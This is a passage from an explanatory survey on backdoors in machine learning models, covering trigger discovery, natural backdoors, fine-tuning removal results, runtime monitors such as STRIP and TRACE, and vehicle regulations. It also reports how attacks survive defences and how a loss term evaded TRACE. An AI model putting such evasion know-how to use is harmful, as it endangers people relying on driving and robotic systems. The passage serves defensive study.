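Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) involve a person in the search for triggers in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*. They add a denoising step to a suspect classifier to make it less sensitive to small changes, then alter test images until its classification changes. If the classifier is poisoned, the altered images often contain dense patches of colour related to the trigger. A person cuts out such a patch, or copies its colour, and tests it as a trigger on other images.

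The patches worked as well as the original trigger or better, although the researchers used neither the trigger nor the training data. The same procedure did not break clean classifiers. The procedure works only for patch triggers, and it relies on a person's judgement to choose the patch. The result also means that anyone with access to a backdoored model, not just the attacker, may find another way to set off the backdoor.

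### When the scan finds something

Finding a working trigger in a model doesn't prove that anyone planted it. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary downloaded models for patterns that reliably change a model's answer. They found 315, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9 percent of the picture caused 94 percent of 50,000 test images to be assigned to a single class. In a model that judges film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the verdict on 90 percent of the test texts.

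Tao and colleagues call these natural backdoors and attribute them mainly to the make-up of the training data. The TrojAI programme also found them, and gives the example of a model that learns to associate cows with grass.

Sun and colleagues' clean classifiers don't necessarily contradict this, because that study relied on patches a person could see, while Tao and colleagues used an optimiser to search for several kinds of trigger, including changes to a whole image. Scanners built for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315 natural backdoors, so a clean scan doesn't rule out natural ones either.

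The origin of a weakness matters little to a safety engineer, because an attacker can exploit both kinds. Tao and colleagues removed the weaknesses they studied by retraining the models on the patterns they had found, which reduced accuracy by less than 2 percent. Someone deciding whether to trust a supplier does need to know the origin, but the scan can't establish it. Better evidence would be a set of mislabelled examples that contain the trigger and come from one contributor, so the investigator would need to return to the provenance record.

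### Removing a backdoor

The TrojAI report describes complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem. The usual method is to fine-tune the model on data the defender trusts, and its success depends heavily on the amount of that data. Schneider and colleagues gave four defences about 12,800 clean images, or 1 percent of ImageNet, to remove their universal backdoor. They stopped any defence that reduced the model's accuracy by more than 2 percent.

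| Attack success rate | 2,000 poisoned images | 5,000 poisoned images | 8,000 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any defence | 80.1% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 70.3% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 73.5% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Neural Cleanse | 70.1% | 95.1% | 95.4% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 73.9% | 94.6% | 95.3% |

Fine-pruning starts by deleting parts of the network that stay inactive on clean images. Neural Attention Distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to match the copy's internal responses. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it, but here every class had its own trigger, so no class stood out.

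Removing the backdoor completely by fine-tuning required about 40 percent of the clean data, or 512,466 images. Few developers could check that many by hand. If the defender has the original dataset, looking for the poisoned images takes much less work. With 2,000 poisoned images in ImageNet, a random sample of about 1,900 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one, and a black-and-white grid in the corner is easy to see. The defender could then search for other images with similar grids, delete them and train again.

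For object detectors, *BadDet+* tested two kinds of fine-tuning on 50 and 100 clean traffic-sign images, about 2 and 4 percent of the training data. In most cases, triggers still made the detectors miss more than 40 percent of the signs. The misclassification backdoors also remained a serious threat in all but one combination of attack, detector and defence. These included the older BadDet attack, which needs only poisoned data and generally survived better than the version with an altered loss. A company with its own fleet could label thousands of images, far more than these tests used, and 3,000 were enough to almost eliminate the football backdoor in a vision-language driving model.

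*BadDet+* did not test pruning, because existing methods are designed for classifiers. Nor did it test defences that inspect each input in use.

### Testing with likely triggers

Developers normally test on clean data. *BadDreamer* assumes a defender who checks ordinary forecast quality but does not exhaustively test rare situations. In *When the World Lies* (2026), an attack on world models used for control, the poisoned model's predictions on clean data stayed close to a clean model's over seven steps.

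The tester therefore has to introduce possible triggers on purpose. The tester can start with those used in attacks on driving: stickers and lights on signs, cones and mud on the road, printed clothing, luggage on car roofs, and cars that pass or brake together. Rare features from the dataset search and patterns from the scan should also be included. The tester should try each trigger at many positions, sizes and distances, and run a clean model on the same scenes for comparison.

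Such a test can find only triggers that the testers thought to try, and a few trials provide little evidence even about those. If a trigger causes no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. For example, if a car stops correctly at a stop sign with a sticker in all 30 trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 10 percent.

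### Watching the system in use

The last chance to catch a trigger is when it reaches the running system. STRIP, a defence for classifiers, blends each incoming image with several random clean ones and checks how much the predicted class varies across the blends. The class varies for an ordinary image, but a strong trigger keeps producing the same one.

In Wenger and colleagues' tests, STRIP caught only 11 to 41 percent of the photographs with trigger objects. STRIP blends each image with other pictures, and a real bandana or tattoo fades in the blend, while a bright edited pattern stays visible. The researchers had set the threshold so that STRIP would falsely flag 5 percent of clean images. For a camera that processes ten frames a second, that would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average.

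#### Defences for detectors in use

Zhang and colleagues tested several defences of this kind on object detectors. They adapted STRIP by averaging prediction uncertainty over all the boxes in an image (described in their supplementary material). The table gives the average AUROC for telling triggered images from clean ones, using YOLOv5 detectors and synthetic traffic-sign scenes.

| Defence | Designed for | AUROC |
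|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Object detectors | 0.91 |
| Detector Cleanse | Object detectors | 0.65 |
| TeCo | Classifiers | 0.56 |
| STRIP | Classifiers | 0.54 |
| FreqDetector | Classifiers | 0.53 |
| SCALE-UP | Classifiers | 0.47 |

The defences designed for classifiers did little better than guessing, or worse. Zhang and colleagues developed TRACE, which uses two tests. The first blends different backgrounds faintly over the image. The detector's confidence in a real object varies with its surroundings, but its confidence in a false object created by a trigger hardly changes. The second pastes a small picture of a stop sign at many places in the image. If the detector misses the stop sign in one area, a trigger there may be preventing it from detecting objects.

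TRACE needs only the detector's output and some public pictures, and averaged about 0.90 over 42 backdoored models. It scored lower when the trigger was a combination of two ordinary objects, with 0.75 for Faster R-CNN on COCO. With the recommended settings, it runs the detector about 80 extra times per image, which would be hard to do in a moving car. Real stop signs look so alike that the detector recognises them against any background, as it does a trigger, so TRACE has to filter them out by comparing them with reference pictures.

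Zhang and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that TRACE resists attackers who know how it works. They trained detectors with an extra loss term that makes triggered images behave like clean ones in both tests. In one setting, this lowered TRACE's score to 0.58 against attacks that make objects disappear, while the trigger still worked 75 percent of the time. An attacker who can only alter data could not add this term, so TRACE protects better against a poisoned dataset than against a dishonest supplier of models.

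#### Robots, planners and LiDAR

Two defences look for visual triggers in a robot model's input images without retraining the model. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) finds parts of the image that get abnormal attention from the model, masks them, and reconstructs the image without them. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small region whose removal returns the model's internal uncertainty to its normal range. Both papers report that attacks succeed much less often, with little loss on ordinary tasks.

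Neither method has an image region to mask if the trigger is a phrase or the arm's starting pose. Guo and colleagues, who used the starting pose as the trigger, leave effective defences for these models to future research. Moving the arm to a random safe position before each task would be a simple precaution.

The robust design in *BADControl* gives the strongest guarantee for simple controllers. LiDAR detectors need their own defences because a cloud of laser points has no direct equivalent of a faint background picture. Comparing the LiDAR detector's result with a separately trained camera model's is a more natural check, though it can't show which is wrong.

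These monitors also need a planned response to an alarm. A robot arm can stop and wait, but a car at motorway speed can't safely brake for every suspicious frame, so a monitor with frequent false alarms could become a hazard.

### What official documents ask for

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes the main types of defence against backdoors and their limits. It is a voluntary reference, so nobody has to pass a test based on it.

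In May 2025, US, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies jointly published more practical guidance on AI data security. It asks organisations to choose reliable sources, track provenance, verify files with hashes, digitally sign trusted versions and restrict access. It also covers the risk from expired domains. Most of these measures belong to the first of the six steps and would not prevent poisoning by an authorised annotator or through a staged scene.

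Two documents apply specifically to road vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification on the safety of AI in vehicles, covers how to specify, verify and maintain datasets throughout a system's life. It mainly addresses errors and poor performance, and leaves deliberate attacks mostly to separate cybersecurity standards. UN Regulation 155, in force since 2021 and binding in the countries that apply it, requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and to monitor vehicles for attacks after sale.

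A poisoned dataset from a supplier falls under the regulation's general duty to manage risk, but the regulation does not specify a test for backdoors in a trained model. A manufacturer would have to decide which scans and triggers to use, how many trials to run and what failure rate to accept, and justify those choices to the approval authority.
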